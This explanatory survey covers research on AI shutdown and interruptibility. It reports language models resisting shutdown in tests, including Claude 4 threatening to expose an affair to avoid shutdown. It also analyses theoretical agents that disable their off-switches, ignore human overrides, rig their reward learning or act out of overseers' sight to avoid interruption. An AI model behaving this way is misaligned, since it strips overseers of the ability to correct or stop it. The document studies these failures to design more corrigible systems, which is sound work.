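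Trainers can sometimes keep the part of an answer produced before it was cut off. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) considers a model that answers several questions in a row. Suppose four attempts at three questions contain zero, one, two and one correct answers before the limit stops them. Trainers can still tell from those counts which attempts were better, but they would lose that information if they discarded every cut-off attempt. El Mhamdi and colleagues' pruning also keeps useful information, because it drops only the interrupted steps rather than whole trips.

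Trainers can end a model's reasoning by inserting a phrase to signal that time is up, which resembles the imposed actions in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme more closely than a hard limit does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls this an interruption and places it at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so that the model learns to cope with different lengths. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance. The comparison measured how well training worked and did not test whether the model learned to avoid the interruptions.

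When an engineer stops a language-model agent during training, the riskiest choice is to score the stopped run as a failure. If runs that reach a length limit are scored this way, the worst result is a terse model. An agent that can run commands may have other ways to keep a run going, and GRPO would reinforce any that worked. Excluding the stopped run from both the update and the average reward removes the pressure to avoid being stopped, but it can also hide from training the bad behaviour that made the engineer step in.

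### Shutdown tests on trained models

*Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, tested whether trained language models let people shut them down. The researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

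David Thorstad reviews the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Their responses to clearer instructions differed:

| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
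| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

In a follow-up, a team at Google DeepMind tested three leading models with the strengthened instructions. Resistance disappeared when the researchers explained that the models only had to request the next problem to comply. It also disappeared when they said the model was being shut down so that people could wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

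In a different test, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this is much evidence about how models would behave in catastrophic situations. Schlatter and colleagues' maths task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, and clearer instructions removed the resistance. He adds that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. That is true only when models are instructed to comply, because GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4 without that instruction.

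### Competing explanations

Ambiguous instructions explain a good deal of the resistance. The prompt asked the models to finish a set of problems, then announced a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, without saying which mattered more. Complying was also odd, because a model had to keep working in order to be shut down. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, as it should if confusion was the cause. Grok 4 fits this explanation least well, because it still resisted two-thirds of the time after the researchers had addressed the conflict with the task.

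The models may instead have been playing a role. Their training text contains many stories about machines that fight to stay on, and a test about shutdown could prompt a model to continue such a story. The blackmail test seems especially open to this reading, since the emails supplied both a threat and a way to respond to it. But a model acting out a survival story should resist more when told that people will wipe and replace it. The DeepMind team saw no resistance in that condition, which counts against both role-playing and a robust drive for self-preservation. This evidence comes from only three models, and giving a reason may have made the request clearer.

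A third explanation is that training rewards models for completing tasks. A model that gets no reward for unfinished work may learn to press on past obstacles, including a shutdown. This could happen even if nobody interrupted the model during training. Thorstad similarly finds the high rates unsurprising, because the researchers prompted the models to complete a task and gave them no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt the task.

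This explanation is consistent with the effect of clear instructions, because an instruction can override a habit that training created. Comparing models from different companies doesn't settle the question, since they differ in much more than their rewards. A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks and stop the same share of runs in each. The trainers would score the stopped runs as failures for one copy and leave them out of both the update and the average for the other. If only the first copy then resisted shutdown under unclear instructions, scoring stopped runs as failures would be the likely cause.

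## Agents that are uncertain about their reward

Clear instructions stopped most of the tested language models from resisting shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason to accept shutdown that does not depend on an instruction. Their off-switch game has one person, one robot and one planned action, whose value to the person is U. The robot does not know U, but it has a probability distribution over it. It moves first and has three options:

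- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The person then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, so both players have the same objective. Researchers call this kind of game an assistance game.

### The value of waiting

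A rational person lets the robot act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), or E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without the person, the robot would choose the better of acting and switching itself off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, the gain is above zero. When E[U] is positive, the gain equals the average loss that the person prevents, E[max(−U, 0)].

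In the earlier rain example, the warehouse robot expected a trip to be worth 0.6. With a rational person at the switch, the expected value rises to 0.8, because the person stops the 20% of trips that would be ruinous. Interruption therefore improves the robot's performance here, whereas it lowered performance when the robot's reward was correct and the rescues only reduced the number of boxes it handled.

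Lightning brings no such gain, because it strikes regardless of the value of U. If it switched the robot off on half of its trips, going out would be worth only 0.3.

### How much human error the robot can tolerate

People also press the button by mistake, or fail to press it when they should. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. Waiting is then worth

(1 − e) E[max(U, 0)] − e E[max(−U, 0)]

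If E[U] is positive, this beats acting at once as long as e is below E[max(−U, 0)] / E|U|. The table shows this limit for two robots whose beliefs about U are normal with mean 1. The last column uses a milder model of error, explained below.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that acting is harmful | Gain from waiting for a rational person | Highest error rate, if errors are equally likely at any stakes | Highest error rate, if errors are mostly close calls |
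|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Both robots expect the action to be worth 1. The first should wait even for someone who is wrong one time in five, but the second should act without waiting for someone who is wrong one time in a hundred, unless most of that person's errors come when acting and not acting are worth about the same.

The people in the earlier rain example were wrong 25% of the time, more than the 20% error rate the robot could accept given its belief. On a single trip, the robot would do slightly better by ignoring them (0.60 against 0.55), but it would miss what it could learn from a rescue for later trips.

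An error rate that is the same for disasters and trifles is probably too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot act, π′(U) is its slope, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because presses depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were independent of U. For a rational person and the first robot in the table, the two terms are 0.70 and 0.31, which gives the gain of 0.40. The last column of the table applies this formula to a person who misjudges U by a normally distributed amount. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any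 pattern of error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Fully updated deference

Learning can move a robot from the first row of the table to the second. Suppose its belief about U starts with a standard deviation of 2, and it observes how people react to similar actions. Each reaction reveals U with an error of standard deviation 1. After four observations, the standard deviation of its belief is just under 0.5. If the mean is still 1, the robot now gains almost nothing by waiting and can tolerate almost no human error.

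Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits because the person's decision carries information about U. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it expects to learn nothing more from that decision and treats any disagreement as the person's mistake. It then acts on its belief about U like any other agent that maximises reward, even if that belief is wrong.

The robot may disable its switch before it has learned everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the only source of information in their game. They write that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. For example, if the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 1.22 to the first robot in the table, while disabling the switch, making the four observations and then deciding alone is worth 1.37. The robot could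 still ask for the person's opinion afterwards, because it values the information, but it has no use for the person's power to enforce a decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject the general claim that a robot no longer needs an off switch once it has learned what people want. They argue that the person may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't, and without that fact the robot could choose something disastrous.

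Another reply is that the robot may never finish learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when the same action is best under two goals. Suppose an action is the single best one under the person's true goal, but ties with one other action for best under another goal. If the robot starts out considering the two goals equally likely, seeing the person take that action once raises the probability of the true goal to only two thirds, even if the person never errs. But this remaining uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if the person's use of the switch would reveal something that their other behaviour does not.

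Designers could also keep the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to the customer, because the robot made less use of the signal. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

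The argument from fully updated deference seems correct within the model. How soon it would matter depends on how fast a robot becomes confident compared with how often people err.

### When obedience costs performance

In the off-switch game, the person makes a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides each time whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, and only the person knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from the orders. Milli and colleagues drop the assumption that the person is rational and ask how much reward a robot loses by always obeying.

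If the robot's model of the person is right, its best policy is to choose the action that scores highest under its average estimate of the weights. On average, this earns at least as much as blind obedience, under which the robot can do no better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues also prove that blind obedience is the best policy if and only if the person is rational.

As the robot learns the weights, it comes to obey only the best orders. If the person gives the best order four times out of five, the robot ends up obeying 80% of orders and replacing the other 20% with better actions. The more often people err, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, although their errors also slow its learning. The previous section described the same loss of deference, which here counts as a gain in performance.

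The result reverses when the robot's model leaves out something that the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that were missing some features could do worse than blindly obedient ones. They also disobeyed more than they should have, because they mistook orders that depended on the missing features for errors. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, and still eventually learned the correct weights. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

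They also propose a test for missing features. The robot always obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether the weights that best explain that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If they often wouldn't, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

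The test relies on a robot that uses the weights that make the person's orders most likely, rather than the average estimate. This robot follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights could make that order best. Misjudging how often the person errs also doesn't change its choices, though it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot. An engineer who distrusts the model might therefore prefer the simpler estimate.

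### A sign error in the reward

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Ryan Carey, drops the assumption that programmers have correctly written down the rewards the robot considers possible. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. In Carey's example, the robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot believes that the bad outcome is worth 54.

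The faulty robot gambles no matter what the person tells it. It can learn from the person which of the two cases it is in, but the gamble looks better to it than the safe action in both. The disaster happens in 5% of runs and lowers the reward by 2.5 on average, which is more than the other runs can earn. A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it.

If engineers instead hard-code the shutdown so that the robot cannot refuse, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that gambles anyway, which earns 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot accounts for the hard-coding when it plans. If it can reach the gamble by a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

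The test that Milli and colleagues propose would catch some errors of this kind, but Carey describes a faulty robot that passes it. The robot cannot tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. Whenever the person chooses the good action, the robot records the category that covers both. Its predictions of the person therefore look perfect, but it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

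Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem holds when the robot's beliefs and rewards contain no errors. But people want a shutdown button precisely for when something else has failed. He therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible within the same framework, but does not construct one.

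### What the person cannot see

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

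| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The overall average is then 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person, who knows this policy, still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0 when asked. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. Always deferring therefore loses 43% of the achievable performance.

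Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring can be optimal for the assistant if the person knows everything the assistant knows, as in the original off-switch game. They also prove that never deferring can be optimal if the assistant knows everything the person knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send one more message to the person can also make it defer less, and in some games it goes from always waiting to almost never waiting.

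Always deferring is optimal again if the assistant can report everything it has seen. In the file example, an assistant that reported the type of code and then waited would earn 2, because the person would approve only the two good combinations. But the person could instead report the version number and let the assistant decide, which would also earn 2. The payoff alone is therefore no reason to prefer the arrangement in which the person keeps control.

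These results all assume that asking does not itself lower the payoff and that the interaction lasts one round. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the joint payoff, so an assistant that chose what the person saw could have an incentive to show less.

### Agents that may not value the answer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth challenges the theorem's assumptions about the robot itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth points out that Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

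An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update correctly may refuse it too. Neth argues that real agents should doubt that they will update correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction.

This objection is weaker for the original game than for assistance in general. If the person is rational and knows U, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off for every value of U, so even a very cautious robot should wait. The robot also doesn't need to update its beliefs correctly, as long as the person's decision takes effect directly. The objection matters when the person can be wrong, or when the robot learns the person's decision and then chooses what to do. Even then, any doubt about updating guarantees only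 that the agent should refuse information in some situation, which need not involve an off switch.

In his other objection, Neth drops the assumption that the robot learns the person's actual preferences. In his example, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Alice says yes 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Suppose Rob sometimes mishears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes". By the error formula above, Rob should book without asking once the chance of mishearing exceeds about 1.2%, even though Alice never makes a mistake.

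A referee suggested to Neth that a designer could avoid some of these problems by building only agents that maximise expected utility. Neth replies that many people care about risk and might want their assistants to do the same. Better microphones or a physical switch would reduce misunderstandings, but the more confident Rob becomes about Alice's tastes, the fewer misunderstandings it can tolerate.

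### Ranking deference above the task

Other designs give the agent a direct reason to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five scores, which the agent earns, in order of priority, for waiting for the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on the lower ones can make up for failing to wait.

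In the file example, task values lie between −5 and 5, and weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The first score, which has weight 23, is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, so acting alone lowers the agent's total by 46. The agent could gain at most 24 + 11 + 10 = 45 from truthfulness, reversibility and the task, so it waits. Nayebi proves that in the one-step game the agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however often the person errs. Because the task still counts toward its total, the agent should also tell the person what type of code it has, if it can, since waiting would then earn 2 instead of 1.

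The performance guarantee is much weaker than the deference guarantee. Nayebi proves that the average task value is at least 0, provided that the person switches the agent off whenever they expect acting to be worse than being off, and that being off is not harmful on average. The agent defers even to an irrational person, but it is then no longer guaranteed to benefit them. Nayebi also proves that, in general, an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, and vice versa.

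Unconditional deference can also reduce performance. If the person errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 1.31 for the first robot in the table of normal beliefs and 0.95 for the second, while acting at once is worth 1 for both. Nayebi's agent waits in both cases, even though acting at once is better in the second.

Carey's sign error would do less damage here. If the error is in the task score and the score stays within its limits, the agent still waits and the person can stop it, but a sign error in the score for waiting would defeat the design. Nayebi also shows that if the agent has learned the scores imperfectly, the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the sum of the learning and planning errors. For the one-step result, however, the learned total score must be close to the true one in every possible history, which is hard to verify for a neural network. Nayebi extends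 the guarantees to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, but proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate them.

### Learning when to ask

Waiting at every step would also take a lot of a person's time. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that learns when to ask. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

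Their first theorem assumes that whenever either player changes policy, that player's own value changes by the same amount as a single shared quantity, called a potential. It also assumes that asking is a burden. Under these conditions, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the person does not lose. This limits the harm from one kind of policy change, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent does the task well.

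The second theorem applies when both players receive the same reward, with penalties for safety violations and for asking and overseeing. Some safe pair of policies then uses the least oversight of any safe pair, and neither player can improve on it by changing only its own policy without making the pair unsafe. Again, the theorem covers safety and the amount of oversight, but not how much task reward the pair collects.

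The players also have to find that pair of policies. If the person always trusts, asking carries a penalty without changing the outcome, so the agent should always play. If the agent always plays, overseeing doesn't change the outcome either, so the person should always trust. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, even if the agent is heading for a disaster. Overman and Bayati cite results showing that players who learn independently in such games settle into a stable pair of policies, but this unsafe pair is also stable.

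In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the learners did coordinate. One agent was trained in a gridworld without lava, then learned to ask near lava when it was added, while the simulated person learned to oversee there. The agent reached its goal without any safety violations, although the person knew nothing about the goal and only picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as agent and one as overseer, on tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The training reduced safety violations, but the overseer was again a model, not a person.

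### Is uncertainty necessary?

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that a safe assistant must represent its uncertainty. In their version of the off-switch game, the person first states some preferences, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate the person's utility from them. The robot always stays under supervision if the person is rational, but if the person sometimes errs, it stays under supervision only if it models its uncertainty explicitly. The result first appeared in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025).

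A robot that is certain that U is 1 calculates no benefit from letting the person prevent harm. If the person errs 5% of the time, the formula gives waiting a value of 0.95, compared with 1 for acting, so the robot acts at once. The same problem arises when a neural network gives the robot a single estimate of the person's utility with no measure of confidence, because the robot then treats the estimate as certain.

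Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference but not sufficient. The robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 is uncertain, yet it bypasses a person who errs 5% of the time. This result does not conflict with Nayebi's, because it concerns robots that defer only when they expect deferring to serve the person's preferences, whereas Nayebi's agent gets a separate reward for waiting.

Benavoli and colleagues add that people can look less rational than they are. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose may choose differently the next time. The robot treats the inconsistency as error and has less reason to defer, so Benavoli and colleagues want it to learn from preferences that leave some pairs unranked.

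For shutdown itself, they supplement uncertainty by giving the shutdown instruction priority over any amount of task reward. The robot uses task reward only to choose between actions that obey the instruction. It can be useful as long as nobody tells it to stop, but it also obeys mistaken instructions to stop, however confident it is that the person would be better off if it carried on.

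## Learning about the reward from being interrupted

A robot can obey every instruction to stop whether or not it learns from them. Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an interruption must have no lasting effect on the values the agent gives its actions. But an agent that is unsure of its reward should change those values when it is interrupted, because people tend to interrupt things that are going wrong.

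The two requirements are compatible only when interruptions are independent of the reward. Under Bayes' rule, an interruption leaves the agent's belief unchanged only if it is equally likely under every reward function the agent considers possible. Otherwise the agent must update its belief, and its action values must change as a result.

### One interruption as evidence

Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that an action is harmful. People interrupt the action 90% of the time if it is harmful and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the action is harmful and people interrupt it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it is harmless and they interrupt it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An interruption therefore raises the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If nobody interrupts, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11.

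If the action is worth 1 when harmless and −1 when harmful, its expected value starts at 0 and drops to −0.64 after the interruption. A learner that does not learn from the interruption keeps its probability of harm at 0.5, so the action's expected value stays at 0, the same as doing nothing.

A learner that discards interrupted attempts but learns from the others can do even worse. Suppose the action is harmful, the robot tries it ten times, and people interrupt nine of the attempts. A robot that counted all ten would put the odds at about 95,000 to 1 in favor of harm. If it deletes the nine and learns only from the one that people let pass, the probability it assigns to harm falls to 0.11. Deleting the rainy trips caused the same bias in the warehouse, but here the bias affects the robot's belief about what people want.

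### Misjudging the reason

These updates are only as accurate as the 90% and 20% figures they use. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, people carry the robot inside because it is raining, whether or not boxes are worth carrying, so being carried inside should not change the robot's belief about boxes.

A robot that wrongly applied the 90% and 20% would put the probability of harm at 0.82 after a rainy first trip. If it stays indoors whenever harm seems more likely than not, it never goes out again, and so never has the dry trips that could correct its belief. It rains half the time, so half of these robots would give up after one trip. A robot whose first trip is dry would still give up if the next two were rainy.

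Forcing the robot to keep going out wouldn't fix the error. Each rescue multiplies the robot's odds that carrying boxes is harmful by 4.5, and each undisturbed trip divides them by 8. The robot becomes almost certain that carrying boxes is harmless if it rains on fewer than about 58% of trips, and almost certain that it is harmful if it rains on more. Its conclusion depends on how often it rains, which has nothing to do with the value of carrying boxes.

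The robot does better if it considers other reasons for the rescue. Suppose it gives even odds that the person is following a rule to bring it in whenever it rains, and never otherwise. A rescue in the rain then raises the probability of harm only to 0.61, and the robot can learn from a few dry trips whether people also interrupt in good weather. But a robot that too readily attributes interruptions to rain will learn nothing from a person who stopped it because it was about to crush a box.

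### Keeping the evidence and leaving out the cost

A designer might try to resolve the conflict by letting interruptions change the agent's belief about its reward but not its estimate of how much reward future interruptions will lose. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme allows this because the button press and the imposed action are separate events. The agent observes the first and performs the second. A learner could use the press to revise its belief and use the imposed action only to choose which table entry to update, as Q-learning does.

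Suppose carrying a box into the warehouse is worth 1 if it is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, and an interruption has just raised the probability of harm to 0.82. The expected reward for a box is now −0.64, so the robot sorts instead, which is worth 4.00. The Sarsa robot would have jammed the button, but for this robot jamming it would be worth only 0.9 × 4.00 = 3.60, because it takes a step and doesn't make the boxes any less harmful.

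The robot would also have to revise the rewards in its old data, because steps it recorded with a reward of 1 per box now have an expected reward of −0.64. An off-policy learner that stores its experience can recalculate these rewards and train on the steps again.

The drawback of this separation is that a robot planning as though nobody will interrupt it again also expects to learn nothing more from interruptions. It has no incentive to jam the button, but unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it has no incentive to keep the button working either.

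The designer could let the robot plan around what it would learn from future interruptions, but not around the reward it would lose to them. The robot could then predict how each plan would change its belief about the reward. If its learning rule is flawed, it may be able to choose the plan that leads to the belief it can most easily satisfy.

### Steering the learning process

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. They describe the learning process as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

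A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy π it follows:

Σₕ P(h | π) × E[R | h] does not depend on π

Otherwise the process is riggable, and the agent can push it towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it:

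P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The off-switch game is uninfluenceable if the robot models the person correctly, because the value U of the action is fixed before the robot moves.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first answer determines the child's reward function. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, while being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the parents always agree, the child discovers a fact by asking, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

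They also turned the example into a small gridworld and trained agents on it with Q-learning. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent gives each career a probability of one half until it asks a parent. They treat the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own estimate | Reward by the mother's answer | Best possible |
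|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most relevant to interruptions. The agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", and that it would then have a reward function that gives it little reward. So it avoids asking and collects the money, which half of its uncertain reward function still rewards. An agent that expected an interruption to lower its estimate of the reward from a promising plan could have the same reason to avoid being interrupted.

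In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because its learning rule counts only answers it has received. Armstrong and colleagues show that the waste can be worse. If asking the mother carried a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, the agent would still ask her and get 9 as a banker, rather than ask the father and get 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either reward function. They prove that every riggable process can produce this behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does.

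Unriggability alone isn't enough, though. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. The two reward functions are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

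A robot that learns from interruptions can bias its own belief by acting where people cannot see it. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that an action is harmful. If it tries the action in plain view, it is interrupted with probability 0.55, which raises its probability of harm to 0.82. Otherwise, its probability of harm falls to 0.11, so the average stays at 0.5. If it tries the action behind a shelf, nobody interrupts, and a learning rule that counts every uninterrupted attempt as approval will always lower the probability to 0.11. The robot therefore expects a reward of 0.78 from trying the action behind the shelf, but only 0.35 from trying it in view, where it would have to drop the action if interrupted. A better rule would account for the fact that people cannot interrupt what they cannot see, and would leave the probability at 0.5.

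### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function that the process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what people would have written.

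In the gridworld, the default policy is to walk straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent no longer gains by avoiding her or by asking the father instead. If it already knows what she would say, it acts on that without asking. It achieved the best possible reward in every row of the table, partly because the experiment uses the same default policy to define the correct answer.

The warehouse robot's default might be to work in full view. The robot would then judge an action by how people would have reacted if they had seen it, so it would gain nothing by hiding.

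The choice of default policy limits what the agent can learn. If the default policy never left the warehouse, nobody would have interrupted it for going outside, so the robot would keep its original belief about boxes however many times people carried it in. The agent also has to predict how people would have reacted in situations that never happened, and errors in those predictions become errors in its reward.

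Designers also lose some freedom to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". People often want an interruptible agent because they haven't settled such things. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

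### Distance driven without a takeover

Robotics researchers have used human takeovers to train real machines for years, usually without giving the machine an explicit belief about the reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane using a single camera. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the car learned to drive as far as possible without a takeover.

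The test road was 250 metres long. Driving straight ahead at constant speed led to a takeover every 23 metres on average. The best version compressed the camera image before learning from it. After 11 training episodes, which took about 15 minutes, it drove the whole road without a takeover. A version that learned from raw images still needed one takeover after 37 minutes of training. Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each version.

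The car counts the future after a takeover as worth zero, as the warehouse robot did after a shutdown, but here the designers want that effect. Takeovers are the car's only information about where the lane is.

The safety driver can "undo" an episode, which restores the network to its earlier state, so that unrelated interruptions don't mislead the car. In the experiments, drivers often did this when other people wanted to use the road. This solves the rain shutdown problem because a person supplies the reason for the interruption. But the driver has to judge that reason correctly. If the car held up traffic by hesitating and the driver undid those runs, the car would never learn to stop hesitating.

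The car could reduce takeovers without driving better. Kendall and colleagues point out that it might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. It would also benefit from any habit that made the driver reluctant to grab the wheel, as when Bob's car followed so closely that Adam dared not brake. Standing still would not help, because the reward is speed. The car had few opportunities to reduce takeovers in these ways on a single lane. The experiment therefore shows that takeovers can teach lane-following, but not that a car trained this way would avoid such behaviour if it could choose its route.

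The car also learns less from each kilometre as it improves, because takeovers become rarer. Kendall and colleagues expect that a car meant to drive better than people would need a different reward.

### Takeovers as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, remove the task reward. The learner gets −1 for the step just before a person takes over and 0 for every other step. They argue that people can often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is a poor model to copy, but the car can still learn to avoid whatever led to the braking.

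In tests of the method on a real robot arm, a person could take over the arm with a 3D mouse. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and succeeded in all 20 test trials after 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a success rate of 95% after seven rounds of practice.

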